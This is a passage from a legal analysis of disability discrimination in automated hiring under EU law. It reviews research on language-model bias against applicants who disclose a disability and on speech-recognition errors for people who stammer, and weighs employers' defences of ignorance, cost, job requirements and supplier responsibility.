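Wang and colleagues compared ten aligned models with their pre-alignment versions and found that alignment had increased the disability penalty in odds by 152%, from about 3% to about 8%. They looked for a cause in the published training data of one model family, Olmo 3. In the safety data, 4.6% of samples mentioned disability, against 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Samples arguing for equality were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. The researchers also suggest that the norm of ignoring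 race and gender works badly for disability, where fair treatment can mean making an adjustment. This explanation is plausible but rests on a few open models. The measured penalty is enough to answer a supplier that says the developer trained the bias out of its model, so a claimant doesn't need to explain the cause.

With the aligned models, reporting a disability lowered a candidate's odds by a further 5% when the CV listed no work experience. That could affect people whose impairment has kept them out of work, although the researchers tested empty work histories, not a two-year gap that included time in hospital.

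In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) asked five smaller language models to choose among three candidates with the same name, gender, race and qualifications. One had declared a disability, one had declared none, and one had declined to answer. Across about 102,000 samples and 16 occupations, all five models most often chose the candidate who had declared no disability. Llama 3.2 and Mistral chose the candidate who had declined to answer more often than the one who had declared a disability, while GPT-4o mini did the reverse.

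This result is compatible with the 6% penalty, although it looks much worse. When candidates are identical except for their answer about disability, even a slight preference can decide nearly every choice a model makes. Real applicants also differ in other ways, which can outweigh a slight preference.

Kamruzzaman and Kim quote Mistral's explanation for choosing the candidate without a disability, which was partly that the lack of a disability suggested a career built "without needing accommodations". Such explanations don't reliably show how a model reached its choice, but an employer whose system produced this one would have great difficulty denying direct discrimination.

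The study also points to a problem for applicants, who usually have to disclose a disability to get an accommodation. If the employer feeds that disclosure into the scoring model, it can lower the applicant's score. An employer can avoid this by sending accommodation requests to a person and keeping them out of the model's input. A claimant should ask whether the employer took these steps.

Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ABLEIST*, had six language models write 2,820 conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate for a job as a teacher or software developer. The disabled candidates were blind, were autistic or had cerebral palsy, and some profiles also gave gender, nationality or caste. The researchers then used a language model, which they had checked against human labels, to search the conversations for eight kinds of patronising or stereotyped language. At least one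 kind appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% (26 of only 60) of those about a candidate whose profile gave no disability, gender, nationality or caste.

The 99.7% figure is weaker evidence of discrimination than it seems, because some of the categories cover things that a lawful employer would do. The researchers counted as harmful a remark that candidates "can be just as productive as anyone else" with the right tools, and an offer of assistive technology to someone who had not asked for it. Article 5 requires employers to consider such tools. Other passages are closer to evidence of discrimination. One model's output questioned whether a blind woman could manage a classroom, and another's raised concerns about how parents would react to a blind teacher, which recalls the customers' objections cited in *Feryn*. Autistic candidates received exaggerated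 praise, including a prediction of bug-free code. But Phutane and colleagues measured language rather than selection, so their study cannot show that disabled candidates got fewer jobs.

This line of research began with a much smaller experiment by Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), reported in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*. They added four disability-related items to a computer science student's CV: a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student organisation. The additions made the CV stronger, yet GPT-4 ranked it above the plain version in only 15 of 60 trials. The result varied with the disability, from 5 of 10 for blindness to 1 of 10 for deafness and none for autism. In one trial, GPT-4's output described the autism CV as putting less emphasis on leadership, although that CV contained the extra leadership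 award.

The method is noisy. When Glazko and colleagues gave GPT-4 two identical CVs, it failed to rate them as equal in 3 of 10 trials, and ten trials per disability are too few to measure the size of any one effect. The result for autism is still hard to attribute to chance, because a model choosing at random would prefer the plain CV in all ten trials only about once in a thousand attempts.

These experiments are good evidence that a language model can mark a candidate down for mentioning a disability. They could help a court to presume direct discrimination when combined with other facts, such as an employer's refusal to say how its software works. But they cannot show that a particular employer's system behaves this way, because the employer may remove disability information, use a model that shows no penalty, or have a recruiter read every CV. Wang and colleagues also recorded only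 whether a candidate reported "a disability", while the Directive's test for indirect discrimination refers to a particular disability. An applicant could overcome most of these limits by finding out the name and version of the model and having an expert run repeated paired tests on the employer's system. None of this helps the applicant with the stammer, because that applicant never mentioned a disability.

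### Speech recognition and recorded interviews

Researchers measure transcription accuracy by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words for every hundred words spoken. According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), the best system makes about 2 errors per hundred words when people read aloud and between 5 and 12 when they speak spontaneously, as in an interview.

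*What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) tested 11 publicly available speech recognition models on 3,430 samples from interviews with people who stammer, comparing the transcripts with what the speakers had meant to say. The best model made 13.85 errors per hundred words, the widely used Whisper made 16.13, and the worst made more than 72. In one sample, the best model transcribed "I had therapy" as "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat."

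For *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services in September 2025 on 732 phrases from eight speakers with dysarthria, a loss of control over the speech muscles that can result from a stroke, cerebral palsy or Parkinson's disease. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), participants spoke to Amazon's Alexa in their natural voices.

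| Speakers | Source | Errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Typical speech, read aloud | *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* | About 2 (best system) |
| Typical speech, spontaneous | *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* | 5 to 12 (best system) |
| People who stammer, interviews | Toyin and colleagues | 13.9 (best of 11 models) to 72.8 (worst) |
| Mild dysarthria, two speakers | Alsayegh and Masood | 0.9 to 7.6 across eight services |
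| Moderate dysarthria, two speakers | Alsayegh and Masood | 17.7 to 31.6 |
| Severe dysarthria, four speakers | Alsayegh and Masood | 51.8 to 68.8 |
| Deaf speakers using Alexa | *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* | None for half of them, 100 for two, 0.6 to 30.9 for the rest |

The recordings and scoring methods differ between studies, so only large differences between rows are meaningful. Toyin and colleagues did not test fluent speakers for comparison, and their best result is close to the upper end of the range for ordinary spontaneous speech. Their method also counts some harmless differences as errors, such as "20 percent" for "twenty percent".

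Suppose the applicant in the running example speaks 150 words a minute and loses thirty of the ninety seconds to blocks and repetitions. The remaining minute yields 150 words, in which, at these error rates, the best model would make about 21 errors, Whisper 24 and the worst model 109. A fluent applicant would fit 225 words into the ninety seconds, with 11 to 27 errors at the rates for spontaneous speech. With the best models, the time limit probably harms the first applicant more than the transcription does. With a poor model the transcript is close to useless, so the supplier's choice of model matters a great deal.

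The supplier's choice of model also affects whether the stammer appears in the transcript. Toyin and colleagues scored the models a second time against exactly what the speakers said, including repetitions. The model that ranked first on this measure ranked fifth at recovering the intended words. If the transcript keeps the repetitions and the software scores it for clear communication, the score partly reflects the stammer, which would strengthen a claim of direct discrimination. People who stammer will also get different results from the same software depending on how they stammer, because the models handled stretched sounds well but repeated fragments of words badly.

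The dysarthria results favour the employer when the impairment is mild. For the two speakers with mild dysarthria, the leading services made between 1 and 2 errors per hundred words, about as few as for typical speech. For the four with severe dysarthria, every service got more than half the words wrong on average, and a claimant could argue that any score based on such a transcript is meaningless. The average across all services ranged from 49 errors per hundred words for one speaker with severe dysarthria to 77 for another, so a diagnosis and a severity label do not predict how well software will transcribe a particular person's speech. Newer models may do better.

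Speech recognition accuracy also varies among deaf speakers. *EvolveCaptions* (2025) states that speech recognition consistently underperforms on the speech of deaf and hard-of-hearing people, and attributes this to training on fluent, non-disabled speech. Yet in the 2026 study, Alexa recognised the speech of half the participants without error and recognised nothing that two others said. A court should therefore not presume that software misrecognised an applicant's speech just because the applicant is deaf.

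A bad transcript harms an applicant only if it lowers the assessment. *Reasoning Beyond Transcription* (2026) tested language models on summarising interviews with children who stammer and judging which statements followed from them. The models' performance was fairly stable at low and moderate levels of disfluency but dropped on the most disfluent recordings. An employer could cite this result to argue that transcription errors did not disadvantage an applicant with a mild stammer, although the result may not hold for job interviews with adults.

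Transcription errors may affect people's judgments more than models' scores. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) reports an experiment in which viewers rated speakers and what they said lower when the subtitles contained errors. The study concerned accents, not disability, and ratings fell by the same amount for speakers with and without a standard American accent. It suggests that a recruiter who reads a garbled transcript may hold the software's mistakes against the applicant.

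No study appears to have followed disabled applicants through the whole process, from speech to transcript to score to rejection. Nor does any appear to have measured how autistic applicants fare in recorded or AI-led interviews. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) examines AI interviewers, but it covers applicants' complaints in general.

One complaint about a commercial interview tool concerns a deaf employee who sought a promotion at the American software company Intuit. Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025) announced that civil rights groups had filed the complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The groups allege that HireVue's technology works worse for deaf and non-white applicants. According to the National Law Review's account of the complaint,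 parts of the interview had no subtitles, the employee asked in vain for captions typed by a person, and she later received feedback advising her to "practice active listening". These are allegations under US law. An EU claimant who proved similar facts would have an ordinary accommodation case, with a specific request and a refusal, and would hardly need a study to support it.

When nobody requested an accommodation, the studies can support a presumption of indirect discrimination if the applicant adds evidence about their own interview. The best evidence is the recording and transcript, which the applicant can request under the GDPR. If 30 of 150 words in the transcript are wrong, published error rates make it hard for the company to argue that the errors were unusual. If the transcript is accurate, the company can answer the research with data from the applicant's own session, as the Dutch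 university did. The applicant would then have to rely on the time limit.

### Emotify and tests that resemble a diagnosis

Some tests may measure the disability itself. On 6 October 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring tests. Like the US litigation against the software company Workday, the complaint targets a supplier. It focuses on Emotify, an "emotional intelligence" test in which applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU (2026) alleges that Emotify closely mirrors clinical tests for autism and may therefore screen out qualified autistic people.

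The complaint relies on California law and the Americans with Disabilities Act, which forbid employers to ask about disability or require a medical examination before they make a conditional job offer. The part of the ACLU's case that rests on this ban concerns what the test would reveal about an applicant, so it does not require evidence of pass rates. The ACLU's press release gives no figures for autistic applicants and includes no reply from Criteria, which does not appear to have responded publicly.

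The Directive has no such rule on medical questions, so an autistic applicant in the EU would have to show a disadvantage. The hiring test's resemblance to a diagnostic test would help, because clinicians use diagnostic tests on which autistic people tend to perform differently. A hiring test with the same tasks would therefore probably mark many autistic applicants down. In *Nobel Plastiques*, the Court of Justice similarly inferred low output from a painful elbow. A psychologist would have to compare the two tests closely, since tests with similar formats can produce different results.

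If the comparison held up, a court could presume that the test disadvantages autistic people as a group without seeing any scores. It could not conclude that one applicant failed because of autism, since diagnostic tests misclassify some people and many non-autistic applicants would also do badly. Under the reasoning in *Brookes*, the applicant would not have to prove that autism caused the failure. The employer could still try to justify the test for work that depends on reading faces, but this would be much harder for a job in accounts. The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work would probably not apply, because Emotify scores the applicant's answers about other people's faces, not the applicant's own face.

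The ACLU made a similar argument in 2024 about the consulting company Aon. It told the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, that Aon's personality test assesses traits such as positivity, emotional awareness and liveliness, which the ACLU links to the medical understanding of autism, depression and anxiety. It had also brought a discrimination charge on behalf of a biracial autistic client, as Law360 reported. Both complaints come from the same advocacy group, but a European court could still use their descriptions of the tests, which an expert can check.

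### Whether an accommodation closes the gap

Hardly any research tests whether an accommodation improves a disabled applicant's result. Glazko and colleagues summarise the closest study, by Kassir and colleagues (2023). The study used data on 400,000 people who took an interactive hiring assessment, which the employer scored with models designed to prevent unequal results. It compared candidates who had used accommodations for colour blindness, dyslexia or ADHD with those who had not, and found that the methods for preventing disparities worked.

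This is good news for disabled applicants and for suppliers, and it comes from real hiring. It does not show what the accommodations achieved, because the study did not compare similar people with and without them. Anyone who needed an accommodation but never asked for one, such as the applicant with the stammer, would have been in the comparison group.

Other researchers have changed the software instead. Glazko and colleagues instructed a customised GPT-4 to avoid ableist bias and apply principles of disability justice. With these instructions, it ranked the CV with the disability items first in 37 of 60 trials, up from 15. For deafness the number rose from 1 to 9 out of 10, but for depression it stayed at 2. Alsayegh and Masood found that asking GPT-4o for a word-for-word transcript cut its errors on severely dysarthric speech from 60.1 to 52.9 per hundred words, but similar instructions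 made some models worse on milder dysarthria. *STEAMROLLER* (2026) presents a system of several AI agents intended to make speech recognition more accurate for people who stammer. These changes are closer to accessibility than to accommodation, but they are evidence that a supplier can adjust its system, sometimes by adding a few sentences of instructions.

Human review is an obvious accommodation, but a reviewer who starts from a low score and a garbled transcript may confirm the rejection. Glazko and colleagues cite research in which even experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI tended to accept its inconsistent recommendations. An applicant who asks for human assessment should therefore ask for a reviewer who will watch the recording without seeing the score or transcript.

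No comparable experiments seem to exist for extra time or written answers in automated hiring. Suppliers' lack of interest may be one reason. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told Law360 in 2024 that suppliers mostly ignore how their products affect disabled people, and that they neglect disability more than race, gender, ethnicity or age.

The lack of research makes the burden of proof more important, because the side that has to prove whether written answers would have helped has no study to cite. How much this matters depends on the barrier. A judge can see without an experiment that thirty extra seconds would make up for thirty lost seconds, and the tribunal in *Brookes* found for the applicant without research on whether short written answers improve autistic candidates' results. But a claim that the scoring model misjudges disfluent speech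 could fail for lack of evidence.

In that case, a test on the applicant's own answers would be more useful than a general study. The company or an expert could correct the transcript by hand, run it through the same scoring software several times and compare the results with the original score. Clearly higher scores would show that transcription errors had lowered the original. If the score did not change, the company could fairly say that better transcription would not have helped. It would still have to answer for not giving the applicant enough time to finish.

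## What the employer can answer

An employer accused of failing to accommodate an applicant can answer that nobody asked for an accommodation, that the change would cost too much, that the test measures something the job requires, or that the supplier built the system. The company in the running example could give all four answers.

### "Nobody asked, and we did not know"

Article 5 of the Directive requires measures only "where needed in a particular case". An employer can't fit a measure to someone's needs without knowing what they are, and a company that receives two thousand recordings has no reason to suspect that one applicant needed another format. Asking everyone about their health would be intrusive and, in Spain for instance, unlawful. If the duty covered needs that nobody had mentioned, an employer could break the law without having had a chance to comply.

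An employer's answer that it refused no request for accommodation is good if it gave applicants a way to ask, but much weaker if it did not. Article 5 requires employers to provide accommodation and refers to what a person needs, not to what they request. It does not contain the word "refuse", and a refusal is not a condition of the duty.

Official guidance supports this reading. Under the European Union's guidelines for employers on reasonable accommodation, the duty begins when a person with a disability needs access to a situation that is not accessible to them, such as a job interview. The guidelines also tell employers to look for barriers in their own policies and practices and remove them. The UN committee that monitors the CRPD went further in General Comment No. 6 (2018), which sets out its interpretation of the convention. In the committee's view, the duty does not depend on a request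 or on proof that the employer knew of the disability. It also applies where the employer should have realised that the person might need accommodation.

Neither document binds a court. The committee's view may carry more weight, because the Court of Justice reads the Directive in line with the convention. But the Court has never ruled on what an employer must know to be liable. In Britain and Denmark, an employer can escape liability if it neither knew nor should have known about the disability.

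Even a "should have known" test could help applicants whom software rejects. The company holds a recording in which any listener would hear the stammer within seconds, but nobody listened because of how the company organised its hiring. A court could treat this as a result of the employer's own arrangements, like the unread mailbox in the German bailiff case. The company could reply that software would then have to look for signs of disability in every recording, which few applicants would want. That is a good argument against automatic detection, but it does not explain why no person listened to the recordings that fell below the cut-off, or why applicants could not say what they needed.

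Applicants have reasons not to ask for an accommodation even when they can. They may not trust the employer, and in the experiments on CV screening some language models marked candidates down for declaring a disability. Others do not yet know they need an accommodation. If the invitation does not mention the ninety-second limit, an applicant who stammers discovers it when the countdown starts, which may be too late to ask for an alternative.

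The Directive does not expressly require employers to ask each applicant what they need, and the highest Irish court and a British appeal tribunal have held that failing to consult or assess someone is not in itself a breach. A duty to give applicants a way to ask for an adjustment is easier to defend, because otherwise they would have a right to an adjustment but nobody to request it from. Without creating a separate duty, courts could hold that an employer may rely on its ignorance of an applicant's needs only if it gave applicants a fair opportunity to disclose them.

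To give applicants a fair opportunity to request accommodation, the employer would have to invite requests before the test and describe the test, including its time limit and what the software scores. The invitation would have to name a person to contact, ask what format the applicant needs rather than what diagnosis they have, and cover every automated stage. The employer would also have to keep the request away from the scoring software. An employer that has done all this has a strong defence against an applicant who said nothing, since it could hardly do more without prying.

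### What employers and suppliers owe before anyone applies

The company did not know about this applicant, but it could have been almost certain that somebody would need another format. If one applicant in a hundred stammers, the chance that none of 2,000 applicants does is about two in a billion (0.99 to the power of 2,000). With 500 applicants the chance is still below 1%, but with 50 it is 60%, so a large employer can foresee the need more reliably than a small one.

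Needs of this kind fall under accessibility. In General Comment No. 2 (2014), the UN committee said that states must ensure accessibility before anyone asks for it, while people can enforce accommodation from the moment they need it. It regards the accessibility duty as unconditional, whereas the duty to accommodate ends where the burden becomes disproportionate. It also expects accommodation to fill gaps in accessibility standards, for example when someone has a rare impairment that the standards did not anticipate.

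The absence of a request is no defence to a breach of an accessibility duty, but the convention places that duty on states, and the Directive contains no equivalent for employers. De Falco (2025) argues that accessibility should extend beyond the workplace in the strict sense to the whole organisation of work, and that AI has made this more urgent. This is a proposal for how labour law should develop, so a rejected applicant could not sue on it today.

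Article 16(l) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it or has it developed, to ensure that it meets accessibility requirements "in accordance with" two earlier directives. The first, the Web Accessibility Directive, covers the websites and mobile apps of public bodies. The second, the European Accessibility Act, covers a list of products and services.

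It is uncertain whether this rule covers interview software sold to a private employer. Noori (2025), in *AI Act Implementation Toolkit*, a guide for the European Disability Forum, interprets it as covering every high-risk system and so requiring developers to design for people with different abilities from the start. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *EU AI Act*, interprets the requirements as applying only to systems already covered by EU accessibility legislation. Its examples are consumer devices, self-service terminals, transport booking, banking and online shopping, but not recruitment.

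The narrower reading follows the words "in accordance with" more closely. The European Disability Forum's *Ensure accessibility requirements for all AI* (2022), written when the AI Act was still a proposal, acknowledges that the Accessibility Act has a limited scope and does not address AI directly. One argument for the broader reading is that the provision would otherwise add rather little to the duties suppliers already had. Recital 80 also calls for "full compliance with accessibility requirements, including" the two directives, which suggests that the legislature had more than those directives in mind. A court could reasonably choose either reading.

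The wider reading would matter a great deal to the applicant with the stammer. Noori expects developers to use the European standard EN 301 549 to show that they comply. For web content, that standard incorporates international guidelines under which users must be able to turn off, adjust or extend a time limit, for example by setting it to at least ten times its normal length. The guidelines make an exception where the limit is essential and extending it would invalidate the activity. The supplier would therefore have to explain why a limit of ninety seconds, rather than two or three minutes, was essential to assessing what someone knows about accounts.

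An applicant cannot rely on this yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for systems of this type take effect on 2 December 2027 and may not cover older software. Even then, a breach of an accessibility rule would mainly help the applicant show that the barrier was foreseeable and that a standard remedy existed. It would not automatically be discrimination.

Applicants to public bodies are better placed, because the Web Accessibility Directive already applies. It exempts third-party content only if the public body neither paid for it nor controls it, so a ministry that buys an interview system and puts it on its recruitment site has no obvious exemption. Public bodies must also publish an accessibility statement with a way to report problems, which applicants can use to send what would be a written request.

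### When having nobody to ask amounts to a refusal

A breach of Article 5 does not require a refusal, but the CRPD defines discrimination as including "denial" of reasonable accommodation, and several national laws refer to refusing it. An employer can argue that denying something means deciding against it, and that it never considered the matter. It can add that if every omission were a refusal, anyone who met a barrier could claim to have been refused accommodation, and the distinction between accommodation and accessibility would disappear.

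The company did decide something, though, when it imposed one format on all applicants without exception. An applicant seeking a written interview ends up in the same position whether the employer answers every such request with "no", deletes the requests unread, or publishes no address to send them to. If only the first counted as a refusal, employers would be safest publishing no address. Courts have good reason to avoid a rule with that effect, and the French Cour de cassation already accepts that a refusal can be implicit.

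A court could still keep accommodation separate from accessibility by asking whether the employer made the format compulsory, whether the applicant needed another one, and whether a reasonable search would have turned up a way to tell the employer. Under this test, an employer with an inaccessible interview would have refused accommodation to everyone who needed another format if it gave no contact address, but if it gave a working one, it would not have refused applicants who never wrote.

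The applicant would also have to persuade the court that they would have used an address if there had been one. In the running example, the applicant looked for one, which is good evidence. Someone who says they would never have disclosed the stammer has a weaker claim based on refusal, but could still challenge the time limit as indirect discrimination.

### "It would cost too much"

Large employers buy automated hiring software to avoid interviewing thousands of people. One telephone call costs little, but an employer cannot fairly offer it to one applicant and refuse it to the next, and if enough applicants ask, the software no longer saves anything. The employer would also need to mark telephone and automated assessments consistently.

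The Court of Justice has said little about when a burden becomes disproportionate, other than repeating the factors in recital 21: cost, the employer's size and resources, and the availability of public funding. In *HK Danmark* it left the assessment to the Danish court, but mentioned that one employer had advertised a part-time post straight after the dismissal and that Danish law provided public money for adjustments. An applicant could similarly argue that a company that already interviews candidates for senior posts by telephone can do the same for a disabled candidate for a junior post.

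Waddington also reports that in *HR Rail*, Advocate General Rantos considered that creating a new post for a worker would be a disproportionate burden, whereas the Court held only that there must be a vacancy. Rantos's view suggests that an employer need not commission a new interview system for one applicant, but it does not help an employer who is asked for a telephone call instead. Waddington adds that in *Tartu Vangla*, Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe noted that nobody had produced evidence that letting the prison officer wear a hearing aid would be a disproportionate burden. Waddington concludes that employers must supply such evidence.

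On the UN committee's interpretation, the assessment takes account of an organisation's overall assets, not just those of one department. A recruitment team in a wealthy company therefore could not rely on its own small budget.

Extra time is the most obvious change for the applicant with the stammer. According to the EU guidelines for employers, accommodation can include changing the speed or rhythm of work, and changing the speed of a test is a small step from that. If the applicant loses thirty of the ninety seconds to blocks and repetitions, and the stammer takes up the same share of any extra time, they would need 135 seconds to get 90 seconds of fluent speech. Thirty extra seconds would give them only 80. Over five questions, a 135-second limit adds less than four minutes to the recording. The cost to the employer depends on whether the software allows a different limit for one person.

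If it does not, the applicant could write the answers or speak to a recruiter. Suppose an interview and the notes on it take a recruiter 45 minutes, at €40 an hour, so that each interview costs the company €30. If all 20 applicants with a stammer at the large company in the earlier example asked for one, it would take 15 hours of recruiter time, or €600. If one in ten of the company's 2,000 applicants asked for one because of any disability, it would take 150 hours, or €6,000. For a company of that size, this is not a disproportionate burden. The cost would reach €60,000 only if all 2,000 applicants asked, and Article 5 gives no right to applicants who do not need the change because of a disability.

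Consistent marking is a more serious concern, because a recruiter who reads five written answers may be more or less generous than the software. The company can reduce the problem by giving the recruiter the criteria the software is supposed to apply. If nobody can state those criteria clearly enough for a person to use them, the company will also find it hard to justify the software's scores.

Some employers could leave a feature out of the score. Suppose the software gives up to 75 points for content and 25 for delivery, and the cut-off is 60. An applicant who stammers gets 52 for content and 5 for delivery, and fails with 57. On content alone, they have 69% of the available points. The employer could fairly object that this is not comparable with a cut-off of 60 out of 100 if applicants generally score higher on content than on delivery. It could instead compare the applicant's 52 with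 the content scores of those who passed. The calculation takes minutes if the supplier provides sub-scores, but could be a substantial project if the system produces only a single number.

Recital 21 makes the employer's size relevant, and it matters more for some changes than for others.

| Change | Large company | Firm of six using the same software |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time | Changes a setting, or tells the supplier to | Depends on the setting, since the supplier may ignore so small a customer |
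| Written answers | A recruiter marks them | The owner reads them |
| Human interviewer | About 45 minutes of a recruiter's time | About 45 minutes of the owner's time |
| Leaving a feature out of the score | Can negotiate for sub-scores | Probably cannot get them, so a burden defence is plausible |

A small firm may be unable to change its hiring software, but it can usually assess one applicant without it. The employer has to show that every suitable accommodation would impose a disproportionate burden, including those that don't require changing the software.

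Public funding further narrows the defence. The EU guidelines list 24 Member States that support accommodation through grants, tax relief or equipment. Latvia and Greece do so to a limited extent, and Cyprus does not. These schemes may not cover a supplier's fee for adapting an interview for someone who is not yet an employee, but an employer that pleads cost should be ready to say whether it checked for funding.

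### "The test measures something the job needs"

Under recital 17, employers may reject applicants who could not perform a post's essential functions even with accommodation. Employers may therefore test for competence, and a test may stop measuring competence if applicants can change it at will. Recital 18 says that the Directive does not require the police, prison or emergency services in particular to recruit people who lack the capacity for the functions they may have to perform. An ambulance control room that needs operators to give clear instructions within seconds has a serious reason to test that ability under time pressure.

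The Directive does not define "essential functions". A court would have to establish what people in the post actually do, separate the core tasks from the marginal ones, and ask whether the applicant could perform the core tasks with accommodation. Job advertisements are useful evidence, but the work existing staff do in a normal week is more informative, because an employer could ask for an "excellent communicator" in every advertisement, whatever the job involves.

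The court must then consider whether the test measures one of those tasks or something applicants need only to take the test. A typing test for a data-entry clerk measures a task the job requires. But if the clerk would use an adapted keyboard at work and has to take the test on a standard one, the test measures skill with a keyboard the clerk will never use. Psychologists who design tests call this construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores caused by something the test is not supposed to measure. The Court objected to a similar mismatch in *Tartu Vangla*, where the prison tested the officer's hearing without the aid he could have worn on duty.

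The running example is an easy case because an accounts clerk seldom has to explain anything to a camera in ninety seconds. A call centre job is harder because staff must speak to customers, so the employer can insist on spoken answers and reject a request to do the whole interview in writing. But that does not mean staff must speak without blocks or repetitions, or end a call after ninety seconds. The employer could test the same ability with a practice call that has no fixed time limit. A simultaneous interpreter probably does need to keep to the speaker's pace, so a time limit may be part of that job.

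Suppliers often produce validation studies, which compare applicants' scores with how well the people hired later performed. A correlation of 0.3 between scores and performance ratings may be commercially useful, but the scores then account for only 9% of the variation in ratings (0.3 × 0.3). More importantly, a study based almost entirely on fluent speakers cannot show that the score works for people who stammer. If blocks and repetitions lower an applicant's score by fifteen points but don't affect their bookkeeping, that score is fifteen points too low, however well the software predicts everyone else's performance.

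Some systems may not measure anything relevant. In *The hidden disability bias in AI-powered recruitment* (2026), a commentary for the Institute for Human Rights and Business, Susan Scott-Parker, who advises businesses on disability, describes an experiment by the German broadcaster BR with software that produced a personality profile from a one-minute video. The same woman lost 10 points when she put on glasses and gained 20 when she put on a headscarf. An employer could hardly argue that her suitability for a job had changed. The example concerns appearance, not speech, but it shows why a court should ask for evidence of what a score measures instead of accepting the supplier's label.

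An employer that uses the same interview and cut-off for warehouse staff, salespeople and accountants can hardly claim to have designed the test around the essential functions of any of those posts. An employer with a separate test for each post, based on an analysis of the work, has a much better answer, but it would still have to accommodate anyone the format hindered for reasons unrelated to that work.

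### "The supplier built it"

The employer may have no access to the model and no contractual right to change it. It may have chosen a reputable product with written assurances that the product was fair to disabled people. If the system then treats a disabled applicant unfairly, the company that designed it seems the natural one to blame.

Article 5 places the duty on "employers" and makes no exception for those who use a contractor. An employer that hired an agency to hold interviews in a building with stairs would still owe a wheelchair user an accessible room. A contract that forbids changes to the software does not make accommodation impossible, because the employer can assess the applicant without the software. An employer that signed such a contract without asking about adjustments created the difficulty itself and should not be able to rely on it as a disproportionate burden.

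Scott-Parker advises employers to require evidence that suppliers have assessed the risk of disability discrimination, and to settle in the contract who is liable if a candidate claims it. The liability clause determines whether the employer or the supplier ultimately pays, but it cannot take away the applicant's claim against the employer.

The Directive is less clear about whether a supplier owes the applicant anything. Article 5 requires only employers to provide accommodation. But Article 3 applies the Directive to "all persons" in relation to recruitment conditions and selection criteria, and the accommodation exception in Article 2(2)(b) refers to "the employer or any person or organisation to whom this Directive applies". The Council evidently expected the ban on discrimination to cover people other than employers. An applicant could therefore argue that a supplier which sets the scoring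 criteria discriminates indirectly, even though it owes no accommodation. The applicant would need national legislation that applies to suppliers, since a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company.

Suppliers may also owe duties under other laws. The AI Act's accessibility rule will bind providers directly once it applies. Karl Groves' *The European Accessibility Act and B2B Software*, a practitioner's article, warns companies that sell HR software that national accessibility rules may go beyond the European Accessibility Act, especially for sales to public bodies. EU procurement law requires public buyers, except in justified cases, to consider accessibility in their specifications for anything people will use. Hogan Lovells notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive now treats software as a product, but the directive would rarely help a rejected applicant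 because it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not lost job opportunities.

Suppliers will also find it harder to justify not testing their systems. According to Orrick, the Digital Omnibus on AI extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. A supplier that says data protection law prevents it from checking how its system treats disabled people will have to explain why it cannot rely on this provision.

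#### The US litigation against Workday

In the United States, *Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether applicants can sue the software supplier rather than the employer. Derek Mobley says that software from Workday, which sells HR systems to employers, rejected him for more than 100 jobs. His claims include race, age and disability discrimination. US employment law applies to employers, employment agencies and their agents, so the court first had to decide whether Workday could be any of these. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court held that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it could plausibly be an agent, because its customers might have delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting or advancing candidates.

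In May 2025 the court conditionally allowed applicants to join a collective action over age discrimination. Mobley had to meet only a low bar for this step, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. That action does not cover disability, but in June 2026 Judge Rita Lin declined to dismiss a disability claim that resembles the European concern about CV screening. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports the allegation that Workday's software can weed out applicants through "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment. Workday says its technology looks only at qualifications and makes no hiring decisions.

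The court has not decided whether Workday's software discriminated. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to reject the proposed race, sex, age and disability classes and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that no evidence shows its AI features scored most of those people, and that plaintiffs reported the same results from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

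Workday argues that the employers made the decisions, while the European employer argues that the supplier built the system. If courts accepted both arguments, nobody would be responsible. EU law avoids this for accommodation by placing the duty on the employer, so an applicant does not have to prove that the supplier was anyone's agent. The American case shows how hard it can be to prove that software scored a particular person, but European applicants can at least request their own data from the employer before they sue.

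### The four answers in the running example

The company's strongest answer is that it did not know about the stammer. But the applicant looked for a contact and found none. A court should therefore reject this answer if it follows the UN committee's approach, or if it holds employers responsible for their ignorance when they gave applicants no way to inform them. A court that requires actual knowledge could accept the answer, at least until the applicant writes to the company. If the vacancy is still open when the company receives that message, it can no longer make this argument.

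Cost is a weak defence here. Marking written answers to five questions might take a recruiter half an hour, which would cost €20 at the rate used above. The company would have to show that this was too much for an organisation of its size, or produce records of so many similar requests that the total became a real burden. It is unlikely to have such records, since it gave nobody a way to make requests.

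The company's argument about the job's requirements would be slightly stronger if the advertisement mentioned presenting monthly figures to managers. The company would have to prove that presenting was an essential function and not an occasional task that a colleague could take over. Even then, the applicant could ask to present a set of figures to a recruiter without a time limit, which would test that ability better than answering questions alone in front of a webcam.

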